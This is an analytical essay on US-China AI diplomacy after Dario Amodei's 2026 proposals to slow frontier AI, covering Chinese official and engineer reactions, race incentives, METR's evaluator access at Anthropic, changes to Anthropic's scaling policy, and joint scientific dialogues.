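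According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei said American companies could slow down only by as much as they led Chinese projects. He also said democracies should keep that lead "as large as possible", NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. With better controls on chips and distillation, he expected to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

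In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although a full pause had been the top level of his plan two months earlier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause that China doesn't join. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he'd want a pause that included everybody, which a Chinese negotiator would also need to know.

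Amodei is asking for China's help while still wanting to hold it back. He has changed his mind about the speed of AI development much more than about China. In September he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", a remark Shultz (2026) reports with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

### How Beijing's officials, newspapers and scholars replied

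Two days after the September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and served nobody's interest, according to The Korea Times. In the reported remarks, he criticised Amodei's tone but did not address the three steps.

State newspapers were harsher. Global Times invoked a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily accused Amodei and the executives who backed him of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. It compared their plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But the same article said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned government dialogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's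 call to put brakes on AI development*.

Foreign readers sometimes treat Chinese state editorials as statements by Xi. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the "Cold War playbook" remark to Xi, though it came from a newspaper editorial. State editorials are a good guide to what a Chinese diplomat can safely say in public, but a less reliable one to what the government would accept in a negotiation.

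The positions of the scholars and industry figures who commented are harder to judge, because some of their best-known remarks appeared in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and editors at Global Times chose whom to quote. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said cheap Chinese open models were threatening Anthropic's business and that Amodei wanted to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gets a higher valuation if it seems to control the future of civilisation.

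Both may be partly right, since chip controls do hurt Anthropic's competitors. But Amodei argued for them before DeepSeek became a serious threat to his sales, and a company interested only in money would not have turned away Chinese-owned customers so readily. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) thinks political analysts in Beijing often study balance sheets and polls, look for a coordinated plot, and miss how sincerely some Americans believe that democracies must lead in AI.

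Sincerity doesn't help Anthropic much in winning Chinese cooperation. A company that wanted only to protect its profits might drop its opposition to Chinese AI in return for a good commercial deal, but no such deal would sway a company that really believes a Chinese lead would endanger the world.

China Daily wanted cooperation on risks that Amodei had also raised, so some of the hostility was probably reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. Chinese government bodies have also warned that AI may go beyond human control. But Amodei said openly that his measures would slow China down, so a Chinese reader could dislike them without being prejudiced.

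### What a DeepSeek engineer wrote

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post about the future of his work. Liu writes kernels, small programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and he expected AI to match him within a year. He saw no point in slowing down, because other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote.

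He didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. He wrote in a post that letting Anthropic control it would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that Chinese technologists online mostly supported the writer, and that several prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down.

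Zhang distinguishes these engineers from the analysts in Beijing. The engineers built their careers in an international community and until recently thought that they and their American counterparts wanted much the same things. Now, she argues, many are concluding that only hostility to China motivates the Americans. Her evidence is mostly blog posts and comments, which attract angry people, so it can't show what most Chinese engineers think. But it is a bad sign that a colleague of the researchers Amodei had declined to call adversaries now writes about his company this way.

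Engineers matter because they would have to carry out any Chinese slowdown. Several methods for checking an AI agreement also depend on staff willing to answer inspectors' questions or report a hidden project. An engineer who thinks Anthropic is the main danger has little reason to inform on his own employer for Anthropic's benefit.

Amodei can't avoid this by saying one thing in Washington and another to the Chinese. Some accounts on the Chinese platform WeChat published full translations of an earlier interview, including his views on export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*.

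Still, Liu's complaint about the arms race is close to Amodei's. Liu would presumably have less reason to object to a slowdown that restricted American companies as much as Chinese ones, if he could see that it did.

### Asking for help while trying to pull ahead

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory for Amodei to seek China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips and trying to widen America's lead.

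The usual reply is that an American lead makes cooperation easier. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic's May paper adds that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety tests.

The argument about time is sound. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and better chip controls would put them 18 months ahead. They could then slow down by a year and still have their original lead. But any time they used for caution would reduce the lead they could bargain with, and after a year's slowdown only six months of it would remain.

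The argument about leverage has another weakness. Leverage is useful in a negotiation if you are willing to trade something, and the obvious thing to trade is access to chips. Amodei rules this out by supporting continued export controls. He can instead offer to slow frontier AI development in the US. That could matter a great deal to a Chinese government that fears a sudden American breakthrough, but only if it could verify the slowdown.

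China would also have to believe that America would use its lead to work on safety rather than against China. This is the commitment problem again, and Amodei's argument that a temporary lead could become permanent makes it worse. Bauschard warns that if America had a large lead, Chinese leaders might think they were running out of time and act while they still could.

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would avoid the contradiction by having the United States give up its lead, which would appeal more to Beijing but much less to Washington.

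Sinha draws on a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In the version he thinks fits Amodei's essay, the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. He says the laggard stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply shrinks.

A simpler calculation with invented figures suggests that either greater fear of a catastrophe or tighter chip controls could persuade China to stop racing. Suppose taking the lead would be worth 100 to China, and racing on while America paused would give it a 30% chance of doing so. Racing also carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm. China expects to gain 30 and lose 15, so it races. If Chinese leaders came to think that a catastrophe would do 300 units of harm, they would expect to lose 45 and would stop. Chip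 controls would also stop China if they cut its chance of taking the lead to 10%, but not if they cut it only to 20%. Controls that strong would have to be far tighter than the present ones, and China could respond by restricting rare earths.

Persuading Chinese leaders that the danger is real may therefore be more promising than putting more pressure on them, and it doesn't require any concession on chips. Sinha counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

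Xiang's objection is strongest against a speed limit or a pause, because those would freeze or widen a gap that China wants to close. It is much weaker against a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. An epidemic would threaten both countries regardless of which had the better models, so China could accept such a ban and still complain about chips.

Amodei could also tone down his language without changing any policy. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites research in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against shared threats. The tough language might have protected Amodei from accusations of helping China, but Trump still called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

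### What outside evaluators can tell Beijing

AI companies' warnings are weak evidence to people who see them as marketing. Outside evaluators might be more convincing. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

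METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs approval first, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The same report says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

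Chinese officials can read METR's published reports, but they can't see the information the reports are based on. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A foreign government would want those details most when checking whether a developer had slowed down. Without them, Chinese officials would have to rely on six American evaluators working inside an American company.

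Some Americans don't find the arrangement convincing either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators either to be outmatched or to apply for jobs at the companies they watch. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser, says METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. METR's right to publish without approval partly answers these objections, since METR would damage its own reputation by hiding a serious problem, but that right doesn't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

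Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. Mowshowitz thinks the companies that promised employee-like access have not entirely kept that promise, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found that governments turned inspectors away for a similar reason.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to define its fourth level of risk before reaching the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without the full definition, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic answered that a later version had replaced the 2023 policy and that it had defined the abilities that would trigger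 the fourth level.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for dropping the pledge, since a company that stopped alone while a less careful competitor overtook it might make nobody safer. Anthropic would also have been under great pressure to break the pledge, and withdrawing it openly is better than breaking it secretly.

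To a Chinese official, though, the change means that Anthropic will be cautious only as long as its competitors, including Chinese ones, are well behind. It also shows how little a company's pledge binds it, since Anthropic wrote the policy and was able to rewrite it within three years without asking anyone outside the company.

Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Sinha says people expect it to be valued at more than two trillion dollars. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he isn't worried enough to delay the sale. A company gives up little by calling for a slower pace before a share sale, and the call may even impress investors with the power of its product. Slowing down afterwards, with shareholders watching each quarter's revenue, would be much better evidence of sincerity. Some suspect that Anthropic simply wants friendly regulators, but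 Sinha points out that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, which a captured government would be unlikely to do.

Even if Anthropic were completely reliable, it couldn't carry out most of the plan itself. Competing companies may need the government's permission to agree on a speed limit, and only governments can make an agreement with China. The American government has so far refused some of the chip restrictions Amodei wants. In September it was open to selling H200s to China and had held off on sanctions over distillation. Tougher measures could lead China to restrict rare earth exports again. Chinese diplomats can therefore ignore Anthropic and deal with the White House, which is in some ways easier to bargain with.

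### OpenAI's record, and what Chinese companies have promised

OpenAI has been less consistent about China than Anthropic. In June 2023 Altman told a conference in Beijing by video that he hoped Chinese researchers would help make AI safe. In 2024 OpenAI cut off access from China, and Altman wrote in The Washington Post that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI. The following year the company told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled. By September 2026 Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner for Xi. Officials in Beijing may be more willing to listen to him than to Amodei, but they have seen him change his tone before.

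American technology companies have also warned about China for reasons that had little to do with safety, which makes sincere warnings harder to believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead.

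In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese developers signed a joint pledge on AI safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a more favourable view of China than his company usually publishes. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, warns against reading the pledge as proof that the two countries' views are converging. The Chinese word for safety also means security, including the political security that Chen Yixin wrote about.

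Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. Anthropic competes with these developers and advocates chip controls, so a neutral count would be more useful. But if the figure is right, Americans have as much reason to doubt Chinese companies' pledges as the Chinese have to doubt Anthropic's.

### Scientists who kept talking

Researchers from both countries have found it easier to agree. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two and a half years later, Amodei proposed a speed limit on self-improving AI, which addresses much the same danger, so at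 least one of his ideas already had Chinese supporters independent of Anthropic.

Statements signed by scientists bind nobody, and the signers don't run the companies. They are useful because they let Chinese officials hear about risks from people they trust who have no financial stake in the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also asked the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP recommends using the government dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

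Anthropic could help with this before any treaty exists by encouraging METR's evaluators to present their published findings to Chinese scientists and answer questions about how they reached them. This would require no chips, and the evaluators would not have to reveal any trade secrets. Yao and his colleagues would learn little about Anthropic's intentions, but they could judge for themselves whether the danger was real.
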